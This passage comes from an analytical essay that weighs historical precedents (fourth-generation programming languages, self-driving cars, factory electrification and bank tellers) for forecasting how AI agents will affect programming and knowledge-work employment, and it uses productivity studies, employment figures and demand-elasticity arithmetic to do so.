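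By 1991 the expected cause had changed. Ed Yourdon predicted that foreign competition would cause massive unemployment among American programmers by the end of the decade, as Japanese carmakers had done to American car workers. He explicitly ruled out users writing their own programs as the cause, so his forecast belongs with the offshoring scare. A later article that took its title from his book, *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, asked whether it had happened and answered "no, not yet anyway".

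### Which tools spread

In 1985 INPUT forecast that the market for fourth-generation languages would grow by 32 percent a year for the rest of the decade, enough to quadruple it. By 1991, according to Clarke, companies were using these languages for a considerable share of the applications they developed.

Much of the use was outside the programming department, as Martin had hoped. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981) describes how Dart Industries, a holding company whose brands included Tupperware, installed FOCUS in 1980 and taught about 25 people at headquarters to write their own reports. Dart's programmers still had work to do, and they had more time for complicated systems. At the publisher Scholastic, a vice president used a similar product to set up a sales-call analysis system in under a week, and estimated that conventional programming would probably have taken months.

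Professional programmers were slower to adopt these languages, and used them mostly for prototypes and small systems. Clarke lists their complaints, some of them fair. Programs could run slowly and use a lot of expensive machine time. Some products could not handle several people changing the same data at once, and many worked badly with a company's existing files. Suppliers soon had to let developers write the difficult parts of an application in procedural code.

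Corcoran and Macmillan compared about twenty of these languages in 1982, including ADASCRIPT, SQUIRAL and MARK IV. Few programmers today would recognise most of them. The list also included SEQUEL, an early version of SQL, which became the standard language for business databases. Clarke's article holds up well in most respects, but it allowed only that such databases might "temporarily dominate" in the 1990s, and they still dominate today. SQL became one of the languages programmers are expected to know rather than a replacement for them, and programs in other languages routinely use it to query databases. The other lasting success, the spreadsheet, let millions of people do a kind of programming, but official statistics do not count them as programmers.

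### What the productivity studies measured

According to Jacobson, Martin called a tenfold improvement over COBOL typical and reported gains as high as 80 to 1 for simple business applications. Corcoran and Macmillan report a similar gain at Deere & Co., the tractor maker, where projects took on average a twelfth as long with an IBM tool as they would have in COBOL. But the COBOL times were estimates, and they included separate inquiry and update functions that the IBM tool handled together.

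Researchers were less impressed. Clarke, citing Harel and McLean's *The Effects of Using a Nonprocedural Computer Language on Programmer Productivity* (1985) among other studies, concluded that gains near tenfold occurred only in writing the code, only for very simple procedures, and only in comparison with a very inexperienced programmer. Corcoran and Macmillan describe an experiment by Welty and Stemple in which people even wrote hard queries correctly more often in a language that used the older step-by-step approach than in SQL.

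*Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development* (Misra and Jalics, 1988) compared two fourth-generation tools, dBase III and PC/Focus, with COBOL on development effort, code size and performance, and found that the newer tools did well in some ways and fell short in others. Mresse (1988), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, took this to mean that nobody needed fourth-generation languages, which Misra and Jalics denied. Sheidler (1988), who worked for the company that made PC/Focus, objected in *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'* that a job Misra and Jalics said needed a roundabout solution took only 31 lines. If Sheidler was right, the tool's measured productivity depended a great deal on who was using it.

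Five years later, Middleton (1993, *Computer Language*) interviewed 16 developers who had switched to a fourth-generation language or considered it. He concluded that the benefits were unlikely to cover the costs, which included extra hardware and planning errors, and that productivity depended mainly on social factors. The sample is small, but the findings fit the other evidence.

Much of the disappointment arose because coding is only one part of a project, along with analysis, design, testing and maintenance. If coding is a third of the work and a tool makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 70 percent of the original time, so output per worker rises by a factor of only about 1.4. Even a tool that wrote the code instantly would raise output by a factor of just 1.5. Clarke noted that the share of project resources spent on coding had been falling since the late 1970s, so these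 tools could save less and less.

### Programmer employment since the 1970s

*Enumerating full-time programmers* estimated that the United States had 180,000 of them in 1973, considerably fewer than earlier reports had suggested. It advised colleges to consider whether so many programming courses were justified as job training. Later figures come from several different counts.

| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers | Type of count |
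|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 180,000 | not counted separately | Full-time, from census and wage surveys |
| 1980 | more than 300,000 | not counted separately | Programming jobs |
| 2000 | about 700,000 | about 700,000 | Full-time, household survey |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1.71 million | Full-time, household survey |
| 2024–25 | 121,200 (2024) | 1,717,800 (2025) | Bureau of Labor Statistics occupational profiles |

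The last row does not continue the one above it, because the household survey's series for developers ended in 2019, when the occupational categories changed. Reading the table as one series would suggest that the number of programmers fell by 70 percent in about five years and that the number of developers hardly grew after 2019, and neither conclusion is safe.

Even so, predictions that the profession would disappear were clearly wrong. Programming jobs more than doubled between 1980 and the dot-com boom, as fourth-generation languages spread. In 1997 Stanford News quoted a researcher named Tessler, who said that computer science programs could easily triple their graduates and still leave a shortage. Between 2000 and 2019 the two occupations together grew by about half, from 1.4 million to 2.1 million.

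Within that total, the number of computer programmers, a narrower occupation that codes to other people's designs, shrank by about 40 percent. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* interprets the figures as work moving up a level, with each new tool taking over the most routine part. That is plausible, but the figures cannot distinguish programmers who learned to design software from those whose employers renamed their posts. The dot-com bust and offshoring also occurred in this period. A 1981 forecast that jobs limited to writing code would decline would have taken about twenty years to come true.

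### Cheaper software and the demand for it

The usual explanation for this growth is that better tools make software cheaper, so people want more of it. eWeek's *talent always in short supply* compares software with computers. When computers get cheaper, people buy far more of them rather than spending less on the same number. Whether cheaper software means more jobs depends on the elasticity of demand for it.

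1. Output per worker rises by a factor *g*. If each programmer produces twice as much, *g* is 2.
2. If the price falls in proportion, software costs 1/*g* of what it did.
3. With a demand elasticity of *e*, the quantity that people buy rises by a factor of *g* to the power *e*.
4. Each worker now produces *g* times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by a factor of *g* to the power *e*, divided by *g*. This is *g* to the power (*e* − 1).

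With *g* = 2, employment rises by 41 percent (a factor of 1.41) if *e* = 1.5 and falls by 29 percent (a factor of 0.71) if *e* = 0.5. At *e* = 1, employment does not change, however good the tool is. The calculation assumes that customers get the whole saving. If software companies keep part of it as profit, the price falls by less, customers buy less extra software, and employment is lower than the formula gives.

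The outcome therefore depends on *e*, which people who use the programming precedent rarely estimate. Tebbutt and eWeek both reasoned that demand would respond strongly, but neither measured the response. It is hard to measure, partly because software has no standard unit. A bank's payment system and a phone game are both software, so it makes little sense to ask how much software a dollar buys.

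Some indirect evidence suggests that demand was strong. The backlogs of the early 1980s show that companies wanted more software than their programmers could supply, and Dart's programmers turned to other projects when users took over the reports. Neither fact shows how much more software companies would have bought at a tenth of the price.

The question cannot be settled from the employment record either. Suppose that tools doubled output per worker between 2000 and 2019, while jobs grew by half. If cheaper software were the only reason for the growth, *e* would be about 1.6. But computers also became much cheaper, and smartphones gave people new uses for software, so demand would have risen even if software prices had stayed the same. If those changes alone doubled the amount of software people wanted, the same figures would imply an *e* of about 0.6. In the first case better tools created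 programming jobs, while in the second they eliminated jobs and other changes in the economy more than replaced them. A forecaster who expects AI to increase the number of programmers because earlier tools did is assuming either that the first case is correct or that another change as large as the smartphone will increase demand.

### AI agents and the limits of the precedent

With fourth-generation languages, people still had to specify most systems in detail, find out why they failed, and maintain them for years. The AI agents of 2026 can carry out long tasks on a computer with little guidance, and they do much of this work too.

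Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Anthropic's AI model Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work, put the AI bill at about $120,000, and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, the rebuild was three to seven times faster, and the saving in labour was probably larger, because one person did most of what a team would have done.

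The Last One's programs were a couple of hundred lines long. The earlier tools all failed to do what their boldest promoters promised, and the long run of wrong predictions mostly reflects that failure. It is therefore weak evidence about what happens to jobs when a tool works as promised.

Rewrites are a favourable case for AI, however, because the old program already fixes what the new one has to do and gives the agent something to check its work against, which a new product lacks. In that sense a rewrite resembles the work of computer programmers as the statistics define them. Companies also put off rewrites that would occupy a team for two years, so some of these projects may be work that nobody would have paid for at the old price. That is the sort of extra demand that the optimists expect.

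If agents can speed up most of a project, the elasticity matters far more than it used to. Suppose they make nine-tenths of the work ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. The project then takes 19 percent of the original time, and *g* is about 5.3. With an *e* of 1.5, the number of jobs more than doubles, and with an *e* of 0.5 it falls by more than half. The elasticity would probably also change over such a large fall in price, because buyers may eventually have most of the software they want.

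*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* accepts that AI can write code as no fourth-generation language could, but still expects the profession to survive. The essay, written by a daily user of Claude Code, argues that writing code was always a chore, and that the real work was deciding exactly what a program should do and taking responsibility for that decision. On this view, AI takes over the chore and leaves the decisions to people, as COBOL and the fourth-generation languages did. The essay also recalls the Programmer's Apprentice, an MIT project that began in the 1970s, whose designers meant it to handle the details while a person made the larger connections and checked its work. Both of the 2026 rewrites divided the work similarly.

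The need for someone to decide what to build is a good reason to expect that some people will keep working on software, but it isn't enough to estimate how many. Developers have never spent all their time on those decisions, and many spend much of their day writing code, testing it and fixing it. If one engineer with agents can do what a team did, the rest of the team will need new projects to make decisions about. Whether there are enough new projects depends on the elasticity of demand for software. The division of labour between people and agents may also shift as agents complete increasingly long tasks.

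If agents reduce the number of people companies need, beginners should be affected first, since they usually start with small pieces of code that someone else has specified. Hiring of early-career developers since 2022 is therefore a better early test than the total number of developers, which could hold steady for years while companies stopped replacing people who left.

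## Self-driving cars and the time from demonstration to deployment

When an AI agent does months of programming in days, people expect other office work to follow soon. Sceptics often reply that self-driving cars once looked nearly finished too. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalls a faultless drive around Palo Alto in an early version of Waymo's car in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was very close, but it took many more years.

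### What companies promised

Between 2016 and 2018, carmakers and technology firms gave specific dates.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | No such drive took place |
| General Motors: driverless taxis in large cities | November 2017 | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch |
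| Ford: a car without a steering wheel, for ride-hailing fleets | August 2016 | 2021 | No such car was in service |
| Lyft: self-driving cars will give most of its rides | September 2016 | 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
| Waymo and Jaguar: up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | March 2018 | About 2022 | Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true, and some were seven years overdue.

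All eighteen forecasts were wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often forecasts of automation fail. They were all about the same technology, and the executives made them within a few years of each other, when they had an incentive to impress investors. If one was wrong, the others probably would be too, so they amount to a single analogy rather than a base rate.

In *Self driving car bets*, a forecaster describes betting at even odds in early 2016 that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. The forecaster easily found people to bet against, because almost everyone disagreed, including people who worked on self-driving cars. The forecaster lost, since the first service that might have counted didn't open until 2022, in Phoenix. But Waymo reached ten cities by the spring of 2026, less than three years after the deadline.

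### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most of the predictions took the form "no earlier than" a given year. Many readers thought them very pessimistic.

Several of Brooks's 2018 predictions have held up well. He expected a limited driverless taxi service in one major US city no earlier than 2021, services in ten cities no earlier than 2025, and services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in the summer of 2026, he declared the last prediction correct 18 months early. To reach 50 cities before 2028, Waymo would have had to expand to five times as many cities in 2027, and it had not said it would try.

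Brooks was most clearly too cautious about a driverless taxi that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within an area, which he expected no earlier than 2032. By the start of 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He was reluctant to count this as a full miss, because people still helped the cars remotely and the cars were more limited than human drivers in where they stopped. He also underestimated Waymo's expansion in 2026. He expected it to finish the year in ten cities, but it had passed that number by September.

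Some of his other predictions were too optimistic. He had said that electric cars would make up 30 percent of US car sales no earlier than 2027, but in 2025 they made up less than 8.5 percent. He had also expected some city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, but now thinks this is unlikely.

Brooks's record looks better than it is because of the form of his predictions. A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so it counts as correct even if the event happens decades later or never. Brooks admits this about his dates for people on Mars, which he now considers wildly optimistic but still expects to mark as "not wrong". His record is good evidence that the executives' dates were too early, but much weaker evidence about when things will happen.

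In an older post, Brooks used the delay to forecast general AI. He argued that any AI able to do everything people do must also be able to drive, so general AI cannot arrive before self-driving cars. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project, thought self-driving cars might take until 2050 or later, and Brooks concluded that experts who expected general AI by about then were far too optimistic. The argument holds if "general" includes driving, but it doesn't help forecast the automation of knowledge work, because a system that cannot drive may still be able to write software or prepare a tax return.

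### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its main American rivals are much smaller or have shut down. General Motors suspended its Cruise service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and closed it a year later. At the start of 2026, Tesla's taxis in Austin still had a safety monitor in the front seat when carrying paying customers.

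In September 2026 Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its own count of cities to 14. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). The company has not given a higher round number since, and in November it said it still carried more than half a million trips a week on surface streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

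Waymo's forecasts still seem too optimistic. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told people to expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, estimates that Waymo now provides 550,000 to 700,000 trips a week and considers it very unlikely to reach a million by then.

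The cars also need more human help than passengers see. Brooks describes three groups of people behind them: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left, and gig workers who get about $20 for small jobs like closing a door a customer left open. California's regulator publishes figures on the remote help, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Between July and September 2026, remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. Brooks wrote that companies were thought to need help every few miles. The published rate is much lower, though the two figures may not measure the same thing, since a car could ask for advice without stopping.

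Self-driving cars that need only a little human help can still overwhelm staff when they all need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections, and Waymo paused the service.

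Freeways have been another problem. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them the following May, after cars had driven into construction zones. According to the US road safety regulator's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Rides resumed in late July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways five days later, and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere.

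### Karpathy's march of nines

In January 2024 Karpathy wrote a blog essay titled *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. The essay treated driving as an early example of a whole job being automated. The change comes gradually, and it moves some human work elsewhere as well as removing some.

Karpathy made the argument about reliability in the October 2025 interview with Patel. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the "first nine", 99 percent reliability adds a second, and 99.9 percent a third. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, and he guessed that Tesla got through two or three of them in his five years there. The gap between demonstration and product is therefore widest where failure has serious consequences, because those products need the most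 nines.

Long tasks require very high reliability at each step. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors on different steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *pⁿ*.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
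| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete about 37 percent of 100-step jobs, and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time would complete about 90 percent. Real errors tend to cluster on difficult steps, so an agent with the same average reliability would usually finish more tasks than the table suggests, and fail badly on the rest.

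The table also shows that each added nine of reliability lets a system complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. If every nine takes the same amount of work, steady effort makes the feasible task length grow exponentially. At Tesla's rate of two or three nines in five years, that length would double every six to nine months. People who expect rapid automation also project exponential growth when they extend the trend in AI time horizons. Karpathy's premise is therefore compatible with fast progress, and the disagreement is over how long each nine takes and how many a given job needs.

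Karpathy based his forecast of a decade on intuition and on what agents lacked, not on the reliability argument. He had said that this would be the "decade of agents" rather than the year of agents. When Patel asked why a decade, he said agents lacked abilities such as lasting memory and using a computer well, and that after about 15 years of watching AI predictions, "it just feels like a decade to me". He said self-driving had reinforced this intuition. Fortune (2025) reports that Karpathy considered his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

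The length of the delay in self-driving depends on the start and end points chosen. The Phoenix service of 2022 came 36 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck and eight years after Karpathy's 2014 ride. Karpathy thinks the end point has not been reached, because he counts self-driving as finished only when most people no longer need a driving licence. A forecaster applying the delay to AI agents also has to choose a starting point for them, and there is no obvious one.

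### What Karpathy said in 2026

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within about two months. He wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand in November 2025, and by December agents were writing 80 percent of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called this the biggest change to how he works in roughly two decades of programming, and said the agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" that month. He also dated the change to December in a later interview with the investment firm Sequoia, where he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*).

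He still complained that the models made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised people whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk". He also pointed out that people's judgments of AI depend on which product they have used and for what. Willison (2026) relates that the voice version of ChatGPT ran on a much older and weaker model than users might expect.

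Karpathy reversed his view that agents "just don't work", at least for programming, but he does not seem to have publicly withdrawn or replaced his forecast of a decade, although The Decoder and *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, an essay on the wider shift towards earlier forecasts, both described a complete reversal. The decade was for an agent that a company could use much like an employee or an intern, and writing code is one part of such a job. Still, his view of programming, the part he knew best, changed so much in two months that his intuition about the other parts is less reliable than it looked in October 2025.

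### Where driving and office work differ

Self-driving cars and coding agents are most alike in the harm some errors can do. Karpathy argued that production software is dangerous in the way driving is, since one security flaw can expose the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. He exempted "vibe coding", in which people ask an AI for a program without looking closely at the code. A bug in a personal shopping list app doesn't matter much. Patel responded that a human driver makes a mistake only about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. An agent would also produce seven years' worth of human output in far less time.

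Most knowledge work also allows time for checking, whereas a car has to act within a fraction of a second and cannot undo a turn. A coding agent can run its program in a safe copy of the system, find that it fails, and try again. Suppose the agent gets 99 percent of steps right, and tests let it catch and correct nine in ten of its errors. Its reliability per step rises to 99.9 percent, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37 to 90 percent, without any improvement in the model. Tests can therefore cut errors tenfold, a gain that carmakers had to get from the driving software itself. They help less with the subtle conceptual errors that Karpathy described, because a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

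Regulation slowed the cars more than it will slow most office software. A state agency ordered Waymo off California's freeways, but no comparable agency has to approve a sales forecast or a company's internal database. Medicine, auditing and law are different because they require a licensed person to take responsibility. Karpathy also expects society to push back in other ways, and asked what the equivalent would be of people stopping a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it.

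Expanding a driverless taxi service also requires more vehicles with sensors. Waymo had about 4,500 vehicles in November 2026, after many years of work and a $16 billion funding round that February. Running another copy of an AI model takes computing power, but it doesn't require building a new machine for each customer. Karpathy accepted this point when Patel raised it, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical.

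Software can spread much faster than self-driving cars. Waymo took almost two years to grow from 50,000 to 500,000 rides a week, which is quick for a transport service, and it still has to prepare for each new city. A better coding agent reaches every subscriber at once, but companies may still take years to reorganise their work around it, as factories did with electricity.

Patel raised another difference that is harder to judge. Self-driving teams spent much of their time teaching cars to recognise what they saw and handle unusual situations, while language models already have some of this common sense. Using AI in a new field might then be more like taking a working self-driving taxi to a new city than developing one from scratch. Karpathy was not convinced that the models would generalise that well.

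### Which knowledge work most resembles driving

The delay in self-driving applies more to some kinds of knowledge work than to others, depending mainly on how much harm an error would do and how much chance there is to catch it first. The table lists kinds of work from most to least like driving.

| Kind of work | Cost of an error | Chance to check before it counts | Licence or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
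| Live decisions, such as emergency dispatch or changes to a bank's running systems | High and hard to undo | Seconds or minutes | Often |
| Licensed sign-off, such as audits, prescriptions and court filings | High, often for someone else | Hours or days | Yes |
| Production software | From trivial to a mass data leak | Good, through tests and review | Rarely |
| Reports, translations and market analysis | Usually moderate | Reasonable, but checking can take as long as doing the work | Rarely |
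| First drafts, prototypes and personal tools | Low | The user soon notices | No |

Customer service is only partly like driving. A chatbot has to respond live, as a car does, but a company can make up for most of the chatbot's mistakes with an apology or a refund.

Most jobs include tasks from several of these rows. An accountant drafts schedules, checks figures, advises clients and signs documents. If AI takes over only the drafting and checking, the person who signs keeps a job, while the trainees who used to do that work may not. A delay like the one in self-driving could therefore protect senior staff for years without doing much for trainees.

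Waymo's experience also weakens the idea that automation has to wait for near-perfect reliability. The company has carried millions of paying passengers with a system that still relies on remote staff for many of the cases it cannot handle. Office work could follow the same pattern, with one person answering questions from many AI agents. Karpathy says of driverless taxis that "we haven't actually removed the person" and that the companies have only moved them out of sight. But handling four remote interventions per 100 rides takes far fewer people than driving all 100.

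### What the delay got right and wrong

The people who promised driverless cars by 2020 were wrong about the date and partly wrong about what would arrive. They expected cars that people could own and send anywhere, but the cars now operate as a taxi service that covers parts of some cities, stays off freeways and relies on remote staff. Still, a passenger in San Francisco can summon a car with nobody in it, which the doubters of 2016 did not expect so soon. The early 2016 bet on ten cities allowed about seven and a half years, and reaching ten cities took about ten years, roughly a third longer. The dates given by Lyft and General Motors were off by much more.

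The cars also seem to be safer than human drivers, which matters for judging whether the delay was worth it. Waymo (2026) reports 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles. The company made this comparison itself, and it predates the November freeway incidents.

The effect on jobs is still too small to test anyone's forecast. If a full-time driver gives about 80 rides a week, half a million weekly rides replace the work of roughly 6,000 drivers. Waymo's growth has slowed in its largest market. September was a record month in California, but weekly rides were only about 8 percent above their April peak, and Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove that summer. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would operate in 14 cities by 2026 might still have been badly wrong about how many drivers they would replace.

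## Electricity, computers and other technologies that spread slowly

Self-driving cars arrived late mainly because they were not good enough, but even a technology that works can take a long time to change the economy. Electric motors ran well in factories in the 1880s, yet American manufacturers took about forty years to get most of the benefit. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning that most of the economy uses it and firms must reorganise around it to get the full benefit. People who put AI in the same class as electricity and computers tend to expect its effects on productivity and jobs to take decades, even if the systems improve quickly.

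### Electric motors in factories

The best-known version of this argument is "The Dynamo and the Computer", a short 1990 paper by the Stanford economic historian Paul David. Companies had been buying computers for years, and economists were puzzled that productivity growth stayed low. David replied that someone studying electricity in 1900 would have been just as puzzled. The light bulb dated from 1879, and New York and London had power stations by the early 1880s. Yet at the turn of the century, only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power, according to David's figures, cited in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

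The explanation lies in how steam factories worked. One large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. As a result, according to an article on the History News Network, manufacturers built factories with many floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Machines stood where the shaft could reach them, regardless of the order of the work.

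The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly put one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine had one. Without shafts, a factory could be a single storey with a lighter roof. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and a fault in one place no longer stopped everything else. Most of the gain came from these changes, so owners had to redesign the building to get it.

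Many factory owners had good reason to wait before switching to electricity. Suppose a steam plant costs $10 to run for each unit it makes. A new electric plant would cost $7 a unit to run, plus $4 a unit for the building and machines. That total of $11 is more than the $10 the owner pays now, so the owner keeps the steam plant. When it wears out, a new steam plant would also cost $4 a unit to build and equip, for a total of $14, so the owner switches to electricity. Working steam plants therefore delayed electrification until they wore out, while growing industries that needed new buildings anyway could electrify sooner.

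Steam engines still supplied around 80 percent of factories' mechanical power at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983). Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and in 1929, 45 years after motors first ran in a factory, it supplied about 78 percent. Total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used, hardly grew in American manufacturing during the 1910s. In the 1920s it grew by about 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

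Change therefore came quickly after a long wait, and a forecaster in 1915 who extended the recent trend would have missed it. David's analogy was a fairly good forecast for computers. American productivity growth picked up about five years after the paper appeared, although the boom faded in the 2000s.

### Adoption lags across many technologies

Electricity is only one analogy, and records exist for many other technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, using records from 166 countries over two centuries. Their adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. They inferred when each country started using a technology from the shape of its growth curve, because growth slows most sharply soon after adoption begins.

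For almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, the method implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn dropped these and a few imprecise estimates, and kept 836. Their average adoption lag was 47 years and the median 35. In the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the average at 45 years.

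This average cannot show that AI will take half a century to matter, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. It covers poor countries as well as rich ones, and the United States was usually among the first to adopt. It also measures when a country started to use a technology, and firms may take decades more to use it well. The data cover major technologies that eventually spread, so they cannot show how often a promising technology fails.

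The lags have also been getting shorter for two centuries. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years after another reached countries with a lag 4.3 years shorter on average, and that lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years, though lags varied enormously.

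| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The choice of class matters here as much as it does for programmers. A forecaster who averages all 31 technologies expects a lag of 41 years. Extending the trend that Fink and colleagues fitted to all 31 gives about eight years for a technology invented in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Their trend for inventions after 1990 alone gives about a year and a half. That last class contains only three technologies, all mobile phone standards, and their spread is measured by how many people the networks cover. Covering a town with a phone signal is much easier than changing how its businesses work.

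### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for putting AI in this class in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and the slower adaptation of organisations, laws and habits. These steps move at different speeds. A laboratory that releases a better model every few months directly speeds up the first step, but a hospital still has to decide who is responsible when the model is wrong.

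Narayanan and Kapoor expect widespread adoption of AI to take decades, as it did with electricity, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. They also doubt that test scores are a good measure of usefulness, noting that the bar exam leaves out most of what lawyers do. They expect workers to spend more time specifying tasks and supervising AI, much as factory workers went from lifting loads to operating cranes.

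In a September 2025 follow-up, they clarified that even a "normal" technology could transform society as industrialisation did. Two months later they published a joint statement with some of the forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that it would not be normal if such a system came soon. So the reference class applies only up to some level of capability, and forecasters cannot use the history of electricity to predict when AI will reach that level.

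Programming agents now finish projects that would have taken a team a year or more, so capability in that field has advanced much faster than a forecast of slow change would suggest. The part of the argument about organisations is harder to judge, because three or four years is too short to test a prediction about decades.

### Does software need a new factory?

The main objection to the electricity precedent is that AI reaches users as software, so companies don't have to demolish buildings or wait for boilers to wear out to adopt it. The short adoption lags for the internet and mobile networks seem to support this.

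Defenders of the precedent reply that firms still have to reorganise. Fink and colleagues note that businesses may need new management practices, or even new business models, to get the full benefit of a technology. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days to process, but people work on it for only three hours and it waits for the next person the rest of the time. AI that does the three hours of work in a minute will barely shorten the ten days. To process claims much faster, the insurer has to change who approves them, which records the system can read and who answers for its mistakes.

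This reply is more convincing about productivity than about jobs. In the insurer's case, AI has removed three hours of paid work, and the firm can save that money without changing its procedures. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little because the workers and machines around it stayed the same, but an AI agent that could take over a whole job, answering the same emails and filling in the same forms, would save a salary at once. The need to reorganise therefore protects workers mainly while AI can do only parts of their jobs.

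New firms also have no old procedures to change. A new factory needed land, a building and machinery, but a small software or accounting firm needs much less and can organise itself around AI from the start. But its customers may be slow to trust it, and in licensed professions it still needs licensed staff.

### Bank tellers and radiologists

People who expect slow change often point to bank tellers, whose occupation survived the cash machines that were expected to eliminate it. Cash machines arrived in American banks around 1970. The economist James Bessen showed that the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But smaller staffs made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Together, these changes imply that the total number of tellers in urban branches fell by only about 7 percent. The United States had about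 560,000 tellers in 2010, slightly more than in 1980.

Critics say this story leaves out why banks opened so many branches. States had long restricted where banks could open them but lifted most of those limits in the 1980s and 1990s, so some of the new branches would have opened even without cash machines. Total US employment also grew by about 40 percent between 1980 and 2010, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

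The story also usually stops in 2010. Customers then began to bank on their phones, and by 2023 there were about 350,000 tellers, more than a third fewer than in 2010. Cash machines had taken over one task inside the branch, but phones meant that customers no longer needed to go there. A prediction made in 1970 that technology would eliminate most tellers' jobs would have been wrong for forty years, but has since begun to look right.

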